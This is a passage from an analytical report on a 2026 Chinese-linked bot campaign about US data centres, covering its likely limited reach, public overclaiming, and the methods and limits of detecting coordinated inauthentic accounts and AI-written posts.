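TNW also reports that each account posted two or three times before X suspended it. The 59 accounts would then have produced at least 118 posts, so some of their posts probably lacked the hashtag, and the search would have missed them.

The 59 accounts were not a random sample of X's 200, so their lack of engagement may not be typical of the rest. A random sample of that size would have been strong evidence, because even if only nine of the 200 had received any engagement, it would have had just a 4% chance of missing all nine. But the archive covers suspended accounts, and the hashtag picked out those that posted about one subject. An account that X removed after three posts had little time to gain followers, while one that survived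 for months might have done better. A few successes could also outweigh many failures, as they did for the Iranian accounts posing as Scots. X could settle the question by publishing the engagement figures for all 200.

The engagement data also don't establish Linvill's statement that nobody saw the posts. Posts with almost no likes can still have views, as the yard-sign network's replies did. At 40 views each, the 90 posts would have had 3,600 views. X's announcement, which included screenshots of the posts, had 3.2 million views, so X probably showed the campaign's cartoons to far more people than the campaign did.

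### What the polls can show

Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area in a University of Pennsylvania survey, up 12 percentage points, or roughly 30 million adults, from an earlier survey in February and March. The later survey ran from 16 June to 19 July, according to Novaknown's *China-Linked Bots Didn’t Create America’s Data-Center Revolt* (2026). All the posts that Linvill found came before the first survey, so they are very unlikely to explain the later rise.

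Other polls found widespread opposition. In May, Gallup put opposition to local data centres above 70%. In August, YouGov found that 24% of Americans thought new data centres were good for the country and 47% thought they were bad. The figures differ partly because Gallup asked about data centres nearby, while YouGov asked about their effect on the country.

A poll shows how many people hold an opinion but not where they got it. Some respondents could have picked up the argument about electricity bills from a fake account, or from a neighbour who had. But they could have heard it in many other places, including the local news articles the fake accounts linked to. The auction reported in those articles had reached its maximum permitted price and still failed to secure as much power as the grid operator wanted. TechSpot also cites a Bloomberg analysis that found price rises of up to 267% in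 areas near data centres.

By August, people had also protested in 42 states, and there were more than 500 moratoriums on data centres, according to TNW. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze data-centre construction in the state and said that he had listened to constituents and that China had nothing to do with it. Jim Prosser, a former head of corporate communications at Twitter, told Axios that if Abbott and Kathy Hochul, New York's Democratic governor, agree on something, it is probably not a Chinese psychological operation.

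Nobody has measured how many people oppose data centres only because of the fake accounts, but a campaign with so little visible response probably changed very few minds.

### From effort to effect

Many public claims treated the campaign's existence as evidence that it had worked. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate*, called China an "extraordinarily influential force" in the debate and cited OpenAI's report, which had found no sign of such influence. Berrien, in *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy*, wrote that the bots had pushed "viral" claims, though X had given no figures for their reach. *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classified the harm as "realized" because the accounts were posting.

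Some public figures went further and attributed the opposition itself to China. Shaun Maguire, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, wrote that "the negative sentiment started with China" and urged people not to "succumb to the PsyOp". Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman, said that foreign operations were dividing Americans and that "it has been working", and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, agreed. Alabama Daily News (2026) reports that Tommy Tuberville, a senator running for governor of Alabama, had already spoken at a business conference and blamed "negative propaganda from China".

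After hundreds of residents protested against a planned 40,000-acre data centre in Utah, its lead investor, the television personality Kevin O'Leary, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the protest organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. Richards (2026) reports in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* that O'Leary later said he had no evidence and now faces a defamation suit. Richards argues that such claims are appealing because they make dissent easier to dismiss.

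A publisher also came under suspicion. X's examples included a post promoting an article from the *Southern Maryland Chronicle*, whose owner told the Washington Free Beacon that he had not paid for the promotion and did not know who ran the accounts.

A more reasonable argument for concern, suggested by the Washington Free Beacon, is that the posts X found may be part of a larger operation that also uses other platforms. Foreign interest in the debate does go beyond 200 accounts. A *New York Times* report, quoted in Slashdot's *China, Russia and Others Seek To Inflame Debate Over AI Data Centers*, describes an article in a Chinese state newspaper and a video from a covert Russian operation. But Linvill had told NPR in June that his team had not found much Chinese activity on data centres, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). Axios' *China fueling U.S.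 data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that AI industry groups that blamed China admitted they could not say precisely how many of the posts against data centres came from there.

Opponents of data centres can overstate their case too. Elena Schlossberg, an activist in Virginia, told Axios that she knew the opposition was organic because she talked to people all over the country. Her conversations show that real opponents exist, but foreign accounts could still have influenced some of them.

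Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, says every report he has seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a big technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. OpenAI needs data centres, and so do the AI businesses of Elon Musk, who owns X. This interest is a good reason to want the underlying data, but it does not make the findings false. OpenAI's conclusion that the campaign failed is more credible because reporting a bigger threat would have suited the company better.

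### Six networks from 2022

Twitter used to let outsiders check such discoveries. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026), Renée DiResta, a former research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, compares X's announcement with six networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 midterm elections. Twitter linked three to China and three to Iran, and gave researchers the networks' tweets. Of 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) had no likes, and the most successful one had 31,303 engagements. She concludes that evidence of a network's effort does not show that it had an impact.

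*Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022), the original analysis, found that one pro-China network produced 44% of the tweets and hardly discussed the midterms. The tweet total also includes retweets of other people's posts. A like on a retweet normally goes to the original author, so many of the tweets without likes may be retweets that could not have received any.

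A network of just 16 accounts, which Twitter linked to Iran, received 1.36 million likes on 24,579 tweets, or about 55 per tweet. Its main persona, "Alicia Smith", had 24,319 followers. Her most retweeted post, a joke that Stephen King's best idea for a horror story was "Trump's America", had 5,452 retweets. The network used the hashtags of a left-wing community whose members promise to follow each other back and often retweet each other. Some members may therefore have shared her posts out of habit or loyalty to the group.

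Another of the Iranian accounts posed as a progressive campaign group and endorsed candidates. Several candidates or organisations thanked it, and a candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook. DiResta and colleagues conclude that the six networks did not get significant engagement from the public. That conclusion is reasonable relative to the whole national debate, but at least two of the networks had accounts with more than 20,000 followers. Researchers could see this only because they had the tweets, and X has not released the tweets from its 200 accounts.

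### Why people overestimate bots

Suspicion of bots was common long before X's announcement. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes two experiments in which researchers at Indiana University tested this suspicion with 964 people, recruited through a website for paid online tasks. The researchers first asked participants what percentage of social media accounts were bots. Participants then labelled 20 Twitter profiles, half of them bot-like, as bots or humans, without being told whether they were right. Afterwards they answered the first question again.

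Participants' average estimate was 31.9% before the task and 37.8% after it, both more than twice the highest Twitter or academic estimate. Participants also thought bots influenced the average user (3.1 out of 5) more than they influenced the participants themselves (2.0). Both ratings rose after the task, and the gap widened slightly.

Yan and colleagues suggest that people generalise from a few examples, much as people who watch a lot of violent television overestimate real violence. They also cite earlier research in which people dismissed accounts with opposing political views as bots. Participants who felt sure they could spot a bot were barely more accurate than the others, and their confidence after the task did not predict their accuracy.

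The rise from 31.9% to 37.8% is weaker evidence of bias than the high starting point. The study had no control group, so it can't rule out that answering the same question twice changed some answers. Half of the profiles were bots, which also gave participants some reason to raise their estimates. The starting point is hard to judge too, because nobody knows the true percentage and people use "bot" to mean anything from a spammer to a fake profile.

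Overestimating bots leads people to dismiss real opinions. Suppose 1,000 accounts oppose a local data centre and 50 of them are fake. A reader who assumes that 32% are bots will dismiss 320 accounts, at least 270 of which belong to real people. X's announcement may have encouraged such guesses, since 200,000 accounts sounds like a lot, though it would be 0.04% of the total if X had 500 million.

Mistaking real people for bots can also be comforting. In 2026 a story spread that Ukrainian strikes on data centres had wiped out Russia's bots, although the evidence did not support it. *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet Texty, quotes DiResta's explanation that the story appealed to people because it described a victory over a common enemy and let them believe that their political opponents were not real.

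## What human-like posting means for detection

In the Indiana University experiments, people who felt sure they could spot a bot profile did little better than everyone else. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites research in which people recognised AI-written text with 50–52% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. A fluent post from a plausible profile is therefore almost no evidence of whether a person or a bot is behind it. Investigators have to look at what many posts or accounts have in common, and at records that only the platform holds.

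| Evidence | What it can catch | What weakens it | Whom it may wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Copied wording, one message in many versions | Rewording, posting the message rarely | Supporters who paste a campaign's suggested post, people who write with AI |
| Account history | Accounts opened in batches, sudden changes of subject or language | Old or stolen accounts | New users, people who return after a long break |
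| Links between accounts | Groups that keep sharing the same obscure posts | Low activity, accounts with different tasks | Activists, fans, news aggregators |
| Platform records | Shared devices, logins or payments | Separate devices and connections, local helpers | Families, offices, agencies, users of privacy tools |

### When no two posts match

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested what happens when a campaign stops copying its own text. They worked with Telegram, where channels broadcast to subscribers, and took real messages from up to 195 public channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in mid-2025. They then added fake channels with posts written by a language model, so they knew which channels belonged to each campaign. Every fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and, in most tests, four more that pushed an invented story.

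The scores below are areas under the curve, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the detector compares | Easy case | Score | Harder case | Score |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Exact wording | All channels post one text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Timing | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One a day, with a vague story | 0.87–0.94 |

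To compare meaning, the program turns each post into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, even when one is in English and the other in Russian. It then counts the closely matching posts that two channels published within six hours of each other, and adjusts for how much they post:

Tie = matching pairs / √(posts by channel A × posts by channel B)

Ten matches give a tie of 0.1 between two channels with 100 posts each, but only 0.01 between two channels with 1,000 posts each. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties.

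Despite the high score of 0.94, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels in that test would have found only one campaign channel on average. In the test that scored 0.87, the average was 0.3. Ordinary news channels often resemble one another more than a quiet campaign's channels do.

The program also made more mistakes with some political groups than others. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, it had to flag 17% of the ordinary ones. It flagged about 30% of channels with alternative views on geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups were very small; only eight channels were Israeli. Still, a platform using such a program could police some political communities much more than others.

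Copied text can also mislead. One group that Elmas and colleagues found during the Israel-Hamas war repeatedly posted the same appeal for Starlink satellite internet in Gaza. The communications blackout it described was real, and people who wanted help had an obvious reason to repeat it.

Model-written text may have a recognisable style even when the wording varies. In another part of the Telegram study, a simple program that looked at letter sequences separated a model's posts from the same channels' real ones with a score of 0.96. But the program learned from labelled examples of that model's writing, which investigators rarely have. Many real people also use language models to draft or translate their posts.

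### What an account's past can add

In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) combined text with profile information and a record of each account's activity. They wrote this record as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a retweet and P for a reply, and measured how far it could be compressed. A string such as RRRRRRRR compresses well because it is regular.

The program was trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest. It correctly labelled 98.46% of accounts in a set that contained the fox8 botnet, and 97.50% in a set with simulated bots. On the fox8 set, that is about seven mistakes among 456 accounts.

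| Information used | Accuracy, fox8 | Accuracy, simulated bots |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Activity only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Post text only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

The profile alone worked at least as well as all the information combined, which suggests that an account's background can reveal a bot even when its posts look human. However, the fox8 accounts came from 2023, while the human accounts came from older collections, some from 2017 to 2019. The program could have learned differences between profiles from different years that have nothing to do with bots.

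Wang and colleagues also did not test the program on a different botnet from the one it was trained on, as investigators would have to do. Stolen accounts, such as Green Cicada's Australian ones, would be even harder to detect, because real people created the profiles and wrote the early posts.

### More alike than chance allows

Accounts that write different things may still share the same posts, links or hashtags. The British election studies measured this similarity and gave popular posts less weight. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) shows that this weighting is not enough, because very active accounts overlap by chance. The typical similarity between two accounts that choose hashtags at random is about 0.2 if each uses ten and above 0.9 if each uses 500.

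Their method therefore compares each pair of accounts with random pairs that are equally active:

1. Measure how similar the two accounts' hashtags are.
2. Deal out hashtags at random to accounts with the same activity, with popular hashtags coming up more often, and measure the similarity again. Repeat this 100,000 times.
3. Calculate how often chance alone produces at least as much similarity.
4. Do the same for links and retweets, and multiply the results.

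The result of the third step is:

p = (1 + random pairs at least as similar) / (1 + all random pairs)

If 499 of the 100,000 random pairs are at least as similar as the real one, p is about 0.005. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. The less active pair had a p below 0.01, so its overlap was suspicious, but the more active pair had a p above 0.9, so chance would usually produce more overlap.

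Multiplying also combines several weak signs into a stronger one. Values of 0.05 for hashtags and 0.04 for links give 0.002. This product isn't a true probability, because people who share hashtags often share links too, but it is still useful for ranking accounts for review.

Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of the method on nine operations that platforms had exposed. The best version averaged about 0.75 on the scale used in the Telegram tests. It scored 1.00 on a Venezuelan operation and 0.97 on the Cuban one. But it scored 0.34 on one of the Iranian operations, where it usually ranked ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the fake ones.

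Even these scores cover only the 4,937 of 9,822 operation accounts that shared enough to compare. A persona that writes its own jokes and seldom shares anything would be left out, however many real people retweet it.

### Logins, devices and payments

A platform can also check login and payment records. If 80 supposed Scots all log in from one device, or one card pays for all their subscriptions, it hardly matters how human their posts sound. Such records are probably the best evidence against a careful network.

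Accounts can share a device or internet address for innocent reasons. A family may share a tablet, an agency may run accounts for 50 clients, and thousands of strangers may appear under one internet address because they use the same mobile provider. People running bot networks can also avoid obvious overlaps, or pay people in the target country to post for them.

DiResta, who spent years checking platforms' findings, writes that technical records might convince Twitter that a network operated from China. But those records did not always establish who ran it, whether the Chinese government directed it or what it was trying to achieve. Outside researchers sometimes found further evidence on other platforms that did not always support Twitter's explanation.

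### People and software together

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people notice what software misses, using data from a five-day experiment on a private social network with 225 recruited participants and 80 bots. The programs that ran the bots had learned by trial and error, earning points when the bots won followers or shifted opinions and losing points when a bot detector suspended one.

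Only 86 participants were active. They reported accounts they suspected of being bots, but did not learn whether they were right. On the first day they made five reports, all wrong, and after the second day they did not measurably improve. Accounts reported several times were more likely to be bots than those reported once. Of the 30 accounts reported once, 47% were bots, compared with six of the seven reported four times. But nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots.

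| Method | Flagged accounts that were bots | Bots found |
|---|---:|---:|
| People's reports, weighted by accuracy | 67% | 51% |
| BotBuster, a detector trained on older data | 56% | 60% |
| Several programs trained on this experiment | 83% | 68% |
| The same programs plus people's reports | 87% | 68% |

Adding people's reports reduced false alarms but did not help find more bots. The best results also relied on information that a platform would lack when a new campaign appears. The programs had trained on other accounts from the same experiment, and the weights given to people's reports depended on how accurate each person turned out to be.

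About half the accounts in this comparison seem to have been bots, since a program that labelled every account a bot was right 51% of the time. If 5% of accounts were bots and the combined method made errors at the same rates, about three-quarters of the accounts it flagged would belong to people.

### X's country labels

On 22 November 2025, X made part of a private record public through a new page called "About this account". The page shows the country or region where X believes an account operates, based mainly on the account's IP addresses.

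Users quickly found popular political accounts in unexpected places. Ortutay (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, describes a Trump fan account with more than 580,000 followers. Its profile gave its location as Mar-a-Lago, Trump's home in Florida, but X placed it in Eastern Europe. Axios (2025) reports that the investigator Benjamin Strick found several supposed female Trump supporters in Thailand.

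Some labels were wrong. X placed the American YouTuber Hank Green in Japan, according to Fortune (2025). Nikita Bier, X's head of product, blamed an outdated method of estimating locations and said that virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through other places, had also caused errors, according to Social Media Today. Bier then promised 99.99% accuracy after an update, which outsiders could not check. At that rate, 50,000 of 500 million accounts would still have wrong labels. Ortutay adds that some users made fake screenshots to accuse Americans of posting from abroad.

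*Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,100 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States but were labeled as being somewhere else with 4,100 whose labels matched. Before the labels appeared, the mismatched accounts posted more about cryptocurrency and shared more material that was misleading or looked like a scam. They did not lean further left or right, and their posts were less toxic.

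After the labels appeared, the mismatched accounts posted 13.1% less than the other group's trend would predict. The fall was 29.2% for accounts in Africa and 24.4% for those in Asia, with no clear change for those in Europe. X had suspended 125 of the mismatched accounts and 14 of the others by the time the team checked. Suspensions may explain a small part of the fall, but the team did not know when they happened.

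Readers responded much as before. Reposts and replies per post changed by −1.2%, with a 95% interval from −6.7% to 4.6%. To see the label, readers have to open the profile and tap the date the account joined, and few do that before they repost a joke, so this result doesn't show that people are happy to repost a foreigner who pretends to be American. A test with the label next to each post would show whether it matters to them.

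A foreign location is also weak evidence of an influence operation. Americans move abroad, travel and use VPNs. The mismatched group included 38 accounts in Puerto Rico and three in the US Virgin Islands, both US territories that X labels separately. Some foreign account holders may want money, since political posts attract an audience for adverts and scams. Fortune found no evidence that foreign states ran the newly exposed accounts. An American label does not rule out a foreign operation either, because the operation can hire Americans or hide its location.

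### Real users are not members

Someone who retweets a fake account every day can look much like another fake account. Both share the same posts, often within minutes, and may use the same phrases. If investigators count that person as part of the network, they accuse an innocent user and undercount the real people in the network's audience.

The post with 1,000 retweets got 300 from the known network and 600 from real people. If investigators mistake 200 of those people for members, their count of internal retweets rises to 500 and their count of retweets from real people falls to 400. This mistake becomes more likely the more loyal an operation's real followers are, so it can make a successful network look as though its members mostly retweeted each other.

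Antonakaki and Ioannidis saw a version of this in a simulation where language models played both the campaign and the ordinary Telegram channels. When some ordinary channels could see the campaign's posts, 15 of them began to repeat its story in their own words. The detector that compared the meaning of posts flagged 11 of those 15 as members of the campaign.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the detector worked badly in the simulation. It flagged more than half of the 120 ordinary channels, including 73% of those that had repeated the story and about 51% of the rest. Posts from the simulated channels were also much more alike than posts from real ones. The danger is plausible, but the size of the effect on a real platform is unknown.

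Investigators can reduce the risk by requiring evidence that doesn't depend on an account agreeing with the network, such as a stolen photograph, a shared device or a matching creation date. They can also check which account was active first. A person with ten years of posts about Scottish football who starts to retweet a new persona is more likely to be part of its audience than part of the network.

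In January 2018, Twitter treated people who had interacted with Internet Research Agency accounts as an audience, notifying about 1.4 million of them in the United States. They had followed one of the accounts, or had retweeted, quoted, liked, mentioned or replied to one during the election period. The figure includes people who replied to argue, so it doesn't measure how many people the agency persuaded. It also leaves out the much larger number who only had the tweets in their feeds.

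Engaging with a fake account doesn't show that someone is unusually gullible, either. In the experiment with adaptive bots, participants who gave more of their likes and follows to bots were better at identifying them. They may have learned from the contact or just had more bots around them to report.

### Who gets to see the data

Outsiders can separate a network's members from its audience only if they have the data. From October 2018, Twitter published archives of the operations it removed, and later shared some with a group of approved researchers. DiResta writes that the Stanford Internet Observatory alone published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. Twitter made its last such release on 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company.

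In 2023 Twitter also ended free access to its data service, including a programme that let academics collect up to 10 million tweets a month. Much of the research on retweets and bot scores depended on that access. Large-scale plans reportedly cost at least $42,000 a month, far beyond most university budgets.

The European Union's Digital Services Act now gives researchers some rights instead. It covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include X, and provides two kinds of access:

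- Qualifying researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can ask a platform for data that is already public, such as posts and their repost counts.
- Researchers approved by a national regulator can request data that is not public. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025.

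Under the second route, researchers can request records of what individual users saw and how they responded, which nearly every study of retweets has lacked. They could then check whether a fake account's retweet appeared in a person's feed before that person shared the post. However, the research must help people understand serious risks within the EU, so a study of only an American election may not qualify. A platform can also ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets.

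Platforms do not always respect researchers' legal right to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the act, partly because it had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

### What to publish

An investigation that reports a network's real engagement should give readers enough to check it:

1. The accounts on the list, why each is there, and how certain the investigators are. Where an account may belong to a real person, approved researchers can see the name without the public seeing it.
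2. How the investigators searched, and which kinds of account they would have missed.
3. Views, likes and retweets for each post, including the failures. A total hides whether one post or a thousand did the work.
4. Internal and external retweets separately, with the number of different accounts behind each.
5. An estimate of how many external accounts belong to people, with the error rates of the method.
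6. The share of each promoted account's retweets that came from the network, which Elmas and colleagues call "coordination reliance".
7. The time of each retweet, so that others can see whether the network's came early enough to help.
8. Results for genuine accounts of similar size that post about the same subjects.
9. The evidence about who ran the network, kept apart from the evidence that anyone responded.

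Error rates are easy to leave out, but they let readers correct a count. The post with 1,000 retweets had 700 external ones, 100 of them from bots. Suppose each came from a different account, and a classifier catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of people. It would flag 80 bots and 30 people, or 110 accounts. A reader who knows the two rates can work backwards:

Share of bots = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

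In this example, the corrected share of bots is (110/700 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 14.3%, or 100 of the 700 accounts. The correction gives the right number of bots even though 30 of the 110 flagged accounts belong to people. It can therefore improve an estimate of real engagement, but it doesn't show which accounts to suspend.
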